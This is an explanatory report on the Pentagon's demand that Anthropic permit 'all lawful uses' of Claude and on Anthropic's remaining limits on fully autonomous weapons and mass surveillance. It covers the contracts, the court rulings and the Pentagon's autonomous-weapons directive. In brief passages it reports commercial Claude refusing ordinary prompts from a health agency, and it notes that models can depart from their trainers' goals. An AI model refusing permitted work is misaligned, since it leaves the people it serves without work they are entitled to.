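# The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of AI and Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance

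## How did the Pentagon come to use Claude, and on what terms?

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree over who decides what the US military may do with a commercial AI model. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, began supplying its model Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024, under contracts that ruled out certain uses. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms allowing every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could let an adversary sabotage government systems. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., and the courts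 have issued conflicting rulings.

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, a name that dates from a 1949 statute. A September 2025 executive order introduced the title Department of War. Both sides use the newer title in their court papers, so "DoW" and "Secretary of War" appear in quotations from the case.

### The company, the model and the negotiators

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law whose directors may weigh safety, ethics and social effects alongside stockholder returns. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, the company began with research and policy work on AI safety and now also builds frontier models, the most capable available.

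Claude, which Anthropic launched in March 2023, is a large language model. Developers train such models on an enormous body of text until they can pick up patterns in language and produce fluent answers, summaries or computer code. Claude draws each response from a probability distribution instead of following fixed rules, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a confident answer can be false. Users can also connect Claude to tools to run code, search online or carry out long tasks with little human direction. Engineers call this agentic use, and mistakes matter more there because the system is taking actions and people may not be checking each step.

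Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, represented the company in the talks. The Pentagon's chief negotiator was Emil Michael, its Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who reports to Hegseth. The two exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025 until early March 2026.

### How a commercial model reaches the military

Anthropic's early route into government was through Amazon, whose cloud business already met federal security standards, rather than through direct sales to the Pentagon. In June 2024 the company announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that two of its models were available in Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government customers.

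A second route opened that November through Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts. Palantir is a prime contractor, meaning it contracts directly with the government, and it can build another firm's model into its own product. Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude would run inside Palantir's AI Platform, on Amazon's infrastructure, in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, a Pentagon security tier for classified data. Analysts send requests to Claude through Palantir's software. The companies said Claude would sift large volumes of data, spot trends, review documents and help officials make decisions quickly while leaving the decisions to them.

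By the time of the dispute, Claude was also running on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven is one of the data platforms in which the Pentagon embeds AI models. Anthropic's complaint, relying on press reports, describes Claude as the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems.

The route determines who has promised what to whom. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that a developer with its own Pentagon contract has different leverage from one whose model is part of a prime contractor's platform. In the second case, the developer may have one agreement with the prime contractor, which has another with the government. The developer's restrictions then apply to military users only to the extent that those agreements include them.

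### What a usage policy is

A usage policy is the part of a contract in which the customer agrees not to do certain things with a model. Anthropic has never supplied a model to any customer without one, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's main filing in the Washington case. Anthropic also trains Claude to decline some requests, and on its commercial products it runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity. The usage policy applies even where Claude would comply, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it on military systems.

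Anthropic's public *Usage Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, covers anyone who submits a prompt, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider and the end users of products that contain it. It bans developing weapons and software for targeting or fire control. It also bans tracking people without their consent, including for "battlefield management". An army that accepted those terms as written could use Claude for little beyond office work. The policy therefore lets Anthropic agree different restrictions with certain government customers, fitted to their mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The dispute began under an earlier version of the public policy, which took effect on 15 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025).

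Restrictions of this kind are ordinary in government purchasing. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that when an agency buys commercial software under the standard federal rules, it starts from the vendor's usual terms. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor must agree and often charges for them. Agencies that order from a government-wide price list take the terms that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiated for everyone.

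The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract for research and prototypes that falls outside those rules. The law sets no default usage rights for these agreements, so the vendor and the government can negotiate restrictions or broad permissions. The Pentagon chose this type of contract for its first direct deal with Anthropic.

### Clearances and contracts before the dispute

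Claude Gov, the family of Claude models that Anthropic built for national security customers, reached the Pentagon through partner platforms in March 2025. Anthropic made it public that June. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using the models and that only people working in classified environments could access them. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could operate in top secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

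The main practical difference between Claude Gov and ordinary Claude is that Claude Gov refuses fewer requests. A commercial model may refuse to process a document with classification markings or answer a question about a military operation, which makes it nearly useless to an intelligence analyst. Anthropic also improved the models' grasp of defence documents, languages important to national security and cybersecurity data. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version, which lacked this tailoring and refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly against the company, but it involved a different product from Claude Gov, and the court found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice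 or even negligence.

That finding comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order is also the best single account of the relationship before the dispute, because it separates what both sides accept from what only one asserts. Both sides accept that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors for the Pentagon, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. The clearance allows the company to support classified projects.

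In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon approved Claude for sensitive work on government clouds, at FedRAMP High, the top tier of the civilian government's cloud security programme, and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the highest cloud certifications for unclassified information, including unclassified information that the government still controls. A separate Level 6 accreditation let Palantir host Claude for classified work.

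Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. The agreement was with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. It covered two years of prototype work and allowed the government to spend up to $200 million, though that limit doesn't show how much Anthropic actually earned. Anthropic described the planned work as finding where frontier AI would help most, building prototypes tuned on Pentagon data, and working with defence experts to anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI. Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir under a separate arrangement.

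CDAO (2025) announced awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI on the same day as Anthropic's and with the same ceiling, as part of what it called a "commercial-first approach" to adopting AI. So the Pentagon was developing relationships with three possible replacements well before its dispute with Anthropic, although Claude was further along on classified systems.

In a civilian deal in August, GSA agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 per agency for up to a year (GSA, 2025). Its announcement lists two products, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, and describes the second as suitable for sensitive unclassified work. The California court's order calls the product in this deal Claude Gov, which is probably imprecise, since Anthropic had restricted the models of that name to classified settings.

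Anthropic maintains in its brief that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon "did not object" to the usage restrictions when it began using Claude Gov, and that it later expanded its use of the models. The company has an obvious interest in that account, but the Northern District of California reached a similar view: before the break, the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a sign of any national security risk, and it granted the Top Secret clearance while they were in force. A clearance is a judgement about whether a company can be trusted with secrets, and a cloud certification is a judgement about data security, so neither amounts to an endorsement of contract terms. The approvals are good evidence that officials did not regard Anthropic as dangerous in 2025, but weaker evidence that anyone senior had considered the restrictions and decided they were acceptable.

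### What the defence policy allowed by January 2026

Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers in stages. The first exceptions, in June 2024, let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. The company's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. All other bans stayed, including those on censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions applied only to models that Anthropic placed at the second level of its own AI risk scale.

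A much larger step was under way by October 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov for cyber operations, provided a human stayed involved. Until then they had used it for tasks such as analysing cyber threats. Claude would also make recommendations about foreign intelligence, not just analyse it. Customers would be able to generate war-gaming scenarios and military training materials, and try out possible future uses in closed test environments that the earlier terms had restricted.

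The source attributed the changes to months of internal thinking about how capable and reliable AI had become. By then, the Pentagon had already begun pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions altogether, in talks that started in September. The public record does not establish whether the company was following its own plan, responding to pressure, or both.

By January 2026 the defence version of the policy permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and certain kinds of intelligence collection, among other activities, according to the court's order. The order does not specify whether a human still had to be involved in the cyber operations. Such operations can include breaking into or disabling an adversary's computer systems, so Anthropic had already accepted a good deal of military work before the dispute that its ordinary customers could not do.

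In the words the court quotes, the defence policy always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic's complaint limits the second prohibition to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". On that reading, the ban covers fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack, and Claude could still support operations in which people make those decisions.

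These two limits remained from a longer list. In 2024 customers could not use Claude for weapons of any kind, so a specific ban on autonomous ones added little. The two limits began to matter in practice once Anthropic relaxed the rules around them. They were also written for the companies that stood between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The court describes the January 2026 policy as one to which the Pentagon's "platform partners agreed". The Pentagon had used Claude under those partners' promises for most of a year by autumn 2025, when it began talks about putting the model on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to remove the restrictions.

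## What did the Pentagon demand, and why?

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its list of banned uses with a single clause. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the clause would let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". It would therefore also cover companies such as Palantir, which had agreed to the old restrictions.

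The autumn 2025 talks concerned GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon built to give its three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The platform opened in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon's press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the platform's models. Separate bans for each vendor would be awkward on a platform like this, since the rules would change whenever an employee switched models.

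### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth made the demand general policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders and military commanders. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued the same day, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

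The order on contracts comes near the end, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The deadline passed on 8 July 2026.

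That scope covers a model that drafts office memos as well as one that helps plan strikes, with no exception for small contracts or unclassified work. Hegseth did not specify whether officials had to reopen existing contracts or only change new ones. He also did not provide text for the clause, define "lawful", or name anyone to settle disagreements about it.

In the same paragraph, Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. Tuning is part of how a developer trains a model, while a usage policy is a set of promises the customer makes. Hegseth treated both as ideological intrusions, and he used similar language about Anthropic's terms in February.

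The Pentagon's reasons begin with speed, the subject of most of the memorandum. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (In AI research, alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend, though he may have meant agreement among officials.) He wanted new models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of his seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from battle management and decision support to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, has stressed that the department has long used too little AI, as Annett and Giordano note in *Artificial Intelligence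 and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Officials with these priorities saw a vendor's usage policy as another source of delay.

The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic for months before the memorandum, so Hegseth was extending an existing demand to the whole industry. His order probably also made compromise harder, because any exception for Anthropic would now depart from his own written policy. By late February, Amodei had said publicly that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use", in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *Anthropic does the bare minimum, but these days that's impressive* (2026).

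### What the clause changes

Under a contract that names prohibited uses, the customer must follow both the law and the vendor's list. An "all lawful uses" clause removes the list. Unlawful uses remain prohibited, so the clause affects only lawful uses that the vendor had banned.

Suppose an agency wants a model to search records about millions of Americans, and government lawyers conclude that the search is legal. Under Anthropic's terms, the agency has promised not to conduct mass surveillance even if the lawyers are right. Under the Pentagon's clause, Anthropic could object only by showing that the lawyers were wrong. It would be arguing with a government that knows far more about the operation and can keep the details secret.

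Named prohibitions also have a weakness, because someone has to decide what "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare" covers. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September ruling in which the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, refers to a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions applied to an overseas operation already under way. The Pentagon's approach of relying on the law has a practical advantage, whatever one thinks of the two limits. The law has grey areas too, but military lawyers already advise commanders on it, and it is the same for every supplier.

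### Who decides what is lawful?

In practice, the Pentagon is the first to decide whether a use is lawful. Its lawyers advise on the proposed use, and the Justice Department can settle the question for the executive branch. A court can overrule them, but only if somebody brings a case, and the people affected by a classified programme may never learn of it. Anthropic would have difficulty reporting a questionable use because it cannot see what military users ask Claude to do.

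What an "any lawful use" clause permits also changes whenever the law does, while a named prohibition stays the same until both sides agree to change it. The clause would permit less if Congress outlawed a practice, and more if Congress repealed a safeguard or executive lawyers adopted a looser reading of an old statute. Neither change would require negotiation with the developer. The parties could avoid this by tying the clause to the law as it stood on a particular date, but Hegseth's memorandum did not require them to do so.

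Many of the rules that restrain the military are the Pentagon's own policies. Breaching such a policy is not necessarily illegal, and the Secretary can easily rewrite it. In his memorandum, for example, Hegseth created the board that can waive non-statutory requirements and ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his new strategy. A company that accepted the clause because existing policy seemed reassuring would be relying on rules that the Pentagon could change on its own.

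Amodei made a related objection about surveillance, telling Michael that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a use could be lawful only because legislators had not thought of it.

### Who answers for military decisions?

The Pentagon's central argument is about democracy. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in March 2026, summarizes the Pentagon's position that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform. Hegseth was blunter in his 27 February post, contrasting the Commander-in-Chief and the American people with "unelected tech executives".

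The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, has defended this view at the greatest length. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the terms of war should be set "by those most accountable to the American people" and never by companies seeking profit. His colleague Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026) added in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable to American power and then decide when the country may use its technology in its own defence. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen supporting Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. That brief shows that some people who have run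 the armed forces did not see the company as a threat to civilian control, though supporting its legal challenge is not quite the same as endorsing vendor limits.

Anthropic accepts that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei (2026) took this position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, adding that the company had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. He had told Michael in a January email that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon on military operations.

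This answer works better for the limit on autonomous weapons than for the limit on surveillance. As Claude's developer, Anthropic is well placed to warn that Claude is too unreliable to run a weapon alone. The limit on surveillance also rests on a political judgement. Amodei wrote that AI can in some cases undermine democratic values, and Anthropic told the California court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Officials can fairly reply that voters chose them, not Amodei, to make such judgements.

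But the accountability argument is weaker than its defenders suggest. Voters and Congress can hold officials accountable only for actions that voters and Congress know about, and much military and intelligence work is secret. Officials also exercise their authority when they sign a contract with limits. They can reject the terms, buy another model or build their own, and they are as accountable for that choice as for any other. The Pentagon had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year before the break.

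### Is a contractual limit a veto?

The Pentagon's main justification for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk was Michael's memorandum of 2 March. In it, he wrote that the company "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. Hegseth had already told Amodei in February that the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold a veto over it.

Unlike a typical veto, Anthropic's limits could not stop an operation by themselves. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that once Claude is running on classified military systems, the company has no access to it and no technical means of disabling or changing it. If officers violated the limits, Anthropic could complain about a breach of contract afterwards or decline to supply the next model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational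 decisions beyond its usage policy.

The best evidence for the Pentagon's position is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. In a later court declaration, he recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court treated this as an offer to relax the ban, which it was, since an absolute ban would have allowed no exceptions. But officers in the middle of an operation would have had to wait for a company executive's approval, which Michael understandably disliked.

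The D.C. Circuit relied instead on how Anthropic trains Claude. The company builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. For the two judges in the majority, Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch" did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon needs new versions and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. The military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth's 30-day target adds to this dependence, because frequent updates give a developer frequent chances to change a model's behaviour. However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model and decide whether to deploy it.

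Even if this worry is justified, an all-lawful-uses clause would not resolve it. A model trained to refuse a task will keep refusing, whatever the contract permits. Government lawyers came close to conceding this in California, where they described a risk that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Concern about a model's training is a reason to buy from someone else, or to specify how the model must behave and test it, but it gives little support to Hegseth's demand.

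### Could the military depend on a supplier that might object?

An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026.

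The evidence is thin. Nothing in the California record shows whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use. Anthropic has suggested that there was a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to what had happened. Michael's own memorandum says the existing terms clearly permitted the use. So the two limits did not prohibit this use, and an all-lawful-uses clause would not have prevented an executive from asking about it.

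The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted that the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Doubt alone can be a problem for a commander, because a unit that has planned around a tool cannot easily replace it halfway through an operation. AFPI similarly argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk, even if the vendor means no harm.

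Amodei responded by offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and he repeated the offer during the talks. The offer addresses the fear of long-term dependence well, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was trying to hold the military hostage. It does less for a unit already in the field, because switching takes time. Hegseth himself allowed up to six months when he ordered Claude's removal. A promise not to withdraw service during an operation would have met that concern more directly, and the two sides could have written one without changing Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

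### Were the limits unnecessary?

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In the negotiations, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases". On this view, Anthropic's bans on these uses cover things the law already forbids or nobody plans to do.

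If the uses Anthropic wanted to prohibit were already illegal or unplanned, keeping its limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little. The Pentagon's better reply is that the limits would cause arguments over borderline cases and set a precedent. Once one vendor has its own list, others may ask for theirs, and a commander would have to keep track of them all. That is a serious objection to vendor limits in general, but it doesn't depend on whether the prohibited uses are illegal or unlikely.

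Statements of intent also describe only what current officials plan. A contract can outlast those officials, and plans change in wartime. Hegseth described the Agent Network project as decision support, which implies that people still decide, so it does not contradict the Pentagon's assurance. But it does show the department working close to the limits Anthropic wanted. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei in February, shortly before giving him a deadline to drop the limits.

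### May a supplier simply refuse?

Suppliers often turn down government terms, and the government usually buys from someone else. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it has never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. It said that an agency can ordinarily end a relationship by terminating a contract for convenience, which requires no breach by the supplier, or by agreeing with a prime contractor to remove a subcontractor. The company's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the government can decline to buy a model that does not meet its needs, as Bloomberg reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A brief publicised by the Society for the Rule of Law, a group of conservative lawyers, says that a company may configure its products as it sees fit and that the Pentagon may refuse them.

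Even Thayer agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic sees its limits as terms of sale that the Pentagon knew about when it started using Claude, while AFPI holds that a supplier takes on wider obligations once the military has come to rely on it. An odd consequence of AFPI's view is that a vendor could lose its freedom to insist on agreed terms simply because its product had proved useful.

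The Pentagon also argued that ordinary procurement tools would be inadequate when Anthropic was a subcontractor and its technology was part of other companies' products. The D.C. Circuit was sympathetic. The majority said a "clean break" spared the Pentagon from examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. The judges found that Anthropic had lost its place because it refused a term "that the Department deemed essential".

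Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat too, Bot Mutiny reports. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon's (2026) litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). While the ruling stands, a developer can still refuse an all-lawful-uses clause, but it may lose far more than the contract.

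## Why did Anthropic refuse to allow fully autonomous weapons?

Anthropic refused because it believes current AI models, including Claude, make too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without a person checking them. The company does not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In his statement of 26 February 2026, Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, such as those now in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense".

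### What does the limit cover?

Anthropic has described the limit in two ways. Its usage policy for military customers banned "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei used the term "fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

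The terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "lethal autonomous warfare" overlap but differ slightly in meaning. A weapon that finds and destroys an unoccupied radar station by itself is fully autonomous, though it may kill nobody. If Claude drew up a list of people to attack and sent their coordinates straight to ordinary guided missiles, no missile would choose its own target, but most people would call the whole operation lethal autonomous warfare.

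Others who write about these weapons have the same trouble with terms. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, notes that countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the terms for different degrees of autonomy, which can lead to dangerous oversights when the military uses the weapons.

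The human's role matters most. A person may have to approve each strike before it happens, which is often called having a human "in the loop". Alternatively, the weapon may pick and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). Or it may operate after launch with nobody able to intervene.

Anthropic's limit clearly permits weapons that need human approval for each strike and clearly bans those with no human involvement, but it is less clear about weapons that a human supervises and can stop. Such a supervisor is not out of the loop "entirely", and Anthropic's complaint in the California case described the ban as covering lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". Both phrases suggest the company would accept real supervision. But many definitions of a fully autonomous weapon include any weapon that can attack without a human decision on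 each target, as does the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's worry about mistakes also applies to a supervised weapon if the supervisor has only seconds to notice one.

### The argument from reliability

Claude can misjudge a situation, a fact the Northern District of California listed as undisputed, and a weapon that acts on the misjudgement may kill the wrong people. Models like Claude can also depart from the goals of the people who trained them or repeat mistaken judgements from their training data, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Amodei told Michael by email that Claude could not currently carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, a view he based on the company's training and testing of the model. Anthropic's usage policy similarly restricts "applications for which Claude has not been developed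 or is not ready".

Even a low error rate can lead to many wrongful attacks. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99 out of 100 vehicles as military or civilian, and it searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military. It will probably identify all 20, but it will also mistake about 10 of the 980 civilian vehicles for military ones, so about a third of the vehicles it selects for attack will be civilian. These numbers are invented, but the same problem occurs wherever real targets are rare. A person checking the model's choices could catch many of these mistakes, while a fully autonomous weapon would attack every vehicle the model misidentified as military.

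An enemy will also try to cause mistakes. The Pentagon's list of reasons an autonomous weapon might fail includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". If hundreds of drones run copies of the same model, a trick that works on one may work on the rest. Soldiers make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one at once.

Amodei also argued that autonomous weapons without proper oversight cannot match the "critical judgment" of trained troops. A weapon could correctly identify an enemy soldier but fail to recognize that he was trying to surrender, or that an attack which made sense an hour earlier no longer did.

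Amodei's statement gives no error rates or test results, so readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic's position is more credible because it went against the company's commercial interest, since claiming that Claude was ready would have protected its military business. The Pentagon's recorded reply did not address the technical point. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and told Anthropic that "many other vendors" had never raised such concerns, which does not show whether any of their models could run a weapon safely.

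### Could better technology lift the ban?

Amodei's statement suggests that Anthropic could allow fully autonomous weapons in the future. He wrote that models are not reliable enough "today", and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve them, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He also wanted "proper guardrails", which he said did not yet exist, so a more reliable model would address only part of his objection.

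He did not describe those guardrails or set a standard of accuracy that would satisfy him. Without an agreed test, Anthropic would in effect decide when to lift its own ban, and the Pentagon could reasonably object to that. The two sides could have named an independent tester or written a required level of performance into the contract.

Amodei may also worry that governments could use autonomous weapons against their own people, a danger that better engineering would not remove. A government that wants to do this usually needs soldiers who will obey, and reliable autonomous weapons would reduce that need. In January 2026 he published a long essay on AI risks, including surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Northern District of California quotes its call for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If this worries Anthropic, it may want some limit to remain even after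 Claude becomes accurate enough. Its case to the Pentagon about weapons, though, rested mainly on reliability.

### What Pentagon policy already requires

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons and does not ban them.

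Its central rule is that designers must build these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The glossary does not define the phrase. The rest of the text makes clear that a person can exercise this judgment well before an attack, for example by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. An officer who understands how the weapon works and sets those bounds may satisfy the rule without ever seeing the target. The directive does not require a human to be "always in the loop", although a Pentagon official describes it that way in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

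Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. One of the three who approve development is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the post Michael holds. The officials have to verify, among other things, that the weapon:

- will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator;
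- takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- has a plan for realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and by the fielding stage has gone through that testing;
- has passed a legal review.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that hit objects such as incoming missiles to protect bases, ships or vehicles from fast or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision clarified the process without placing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

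The directive and Anthropic's limit therefore conflict when senior officials approve a weapon that attacks without human involvement. The military could use the weapon under the directive, but Anthropic's terms would prohibit using Claude to run it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by about 3 September) and review it every year. The Department of War's official policy list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

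A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the dangers a rapid revision would pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened testing or left commanders less room for human judgement. Members of both chambers have also proposed legislation, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports.

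### Three test cases

Anthropic's limit allows Claude to study drone footage and intelligence reports and suggest targets, with an officer approving or rejecting each one. Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon that attacks only the targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if software finds and ranks those targets first.

Human approval of targets can become a formality. An officer who has ten minutes for each target can look at the footage and ask where the information came from, but one who has ten seconds can do little more than trust the model. Although both are "in the loop", the hurried officer will catch few of the mistakes that worry Anthropic. A limit based on reliability should account for how much time and information the officer has, but Amodei's definition mentions neither.

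Missile defence is harder to classify. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles may have no time for a person to approve each shot, so the crew switches on an automatic system and watches it. The directive treats this system as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and exempts it from senior review. Anthropic's limit probably allows it too, since a person can intervene and an incoming missile has nobody aboard. The limit would forbid it under a stricter reading that requires a human decision for every shot.

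The case for autonomy is unusually strong in missile defence. The targets are easy to tell apart from civilians, and the crew could die waiting for approval. The system might still mistake an airliner for a missile, with terrible consequences. Even so, a ban that covered missile defence would be hard to justify, so it is understandable that the two sides later discussed exceptions.

A commander might send a hundred drones into an area with orders to destroy enemy tanks, leaving the drones to find and attack the tanks themselves. Anthropic's limit forbids this if nobody can intervene. The directive would normally require senior review, because "enemy tanks" is a general class and the commander has not selected particular ones, but officials could still approve the mission.

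If the commander instead picks out one formation of tanks and the drones only divide those tanks among themselves, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous under the directive. Anthropic's limit probably permits this too, since a human has chosen whom to attack. A supervisor provides less protection than she seems to if she is watching a hundred drones at once or if the enemy jams her radio link.

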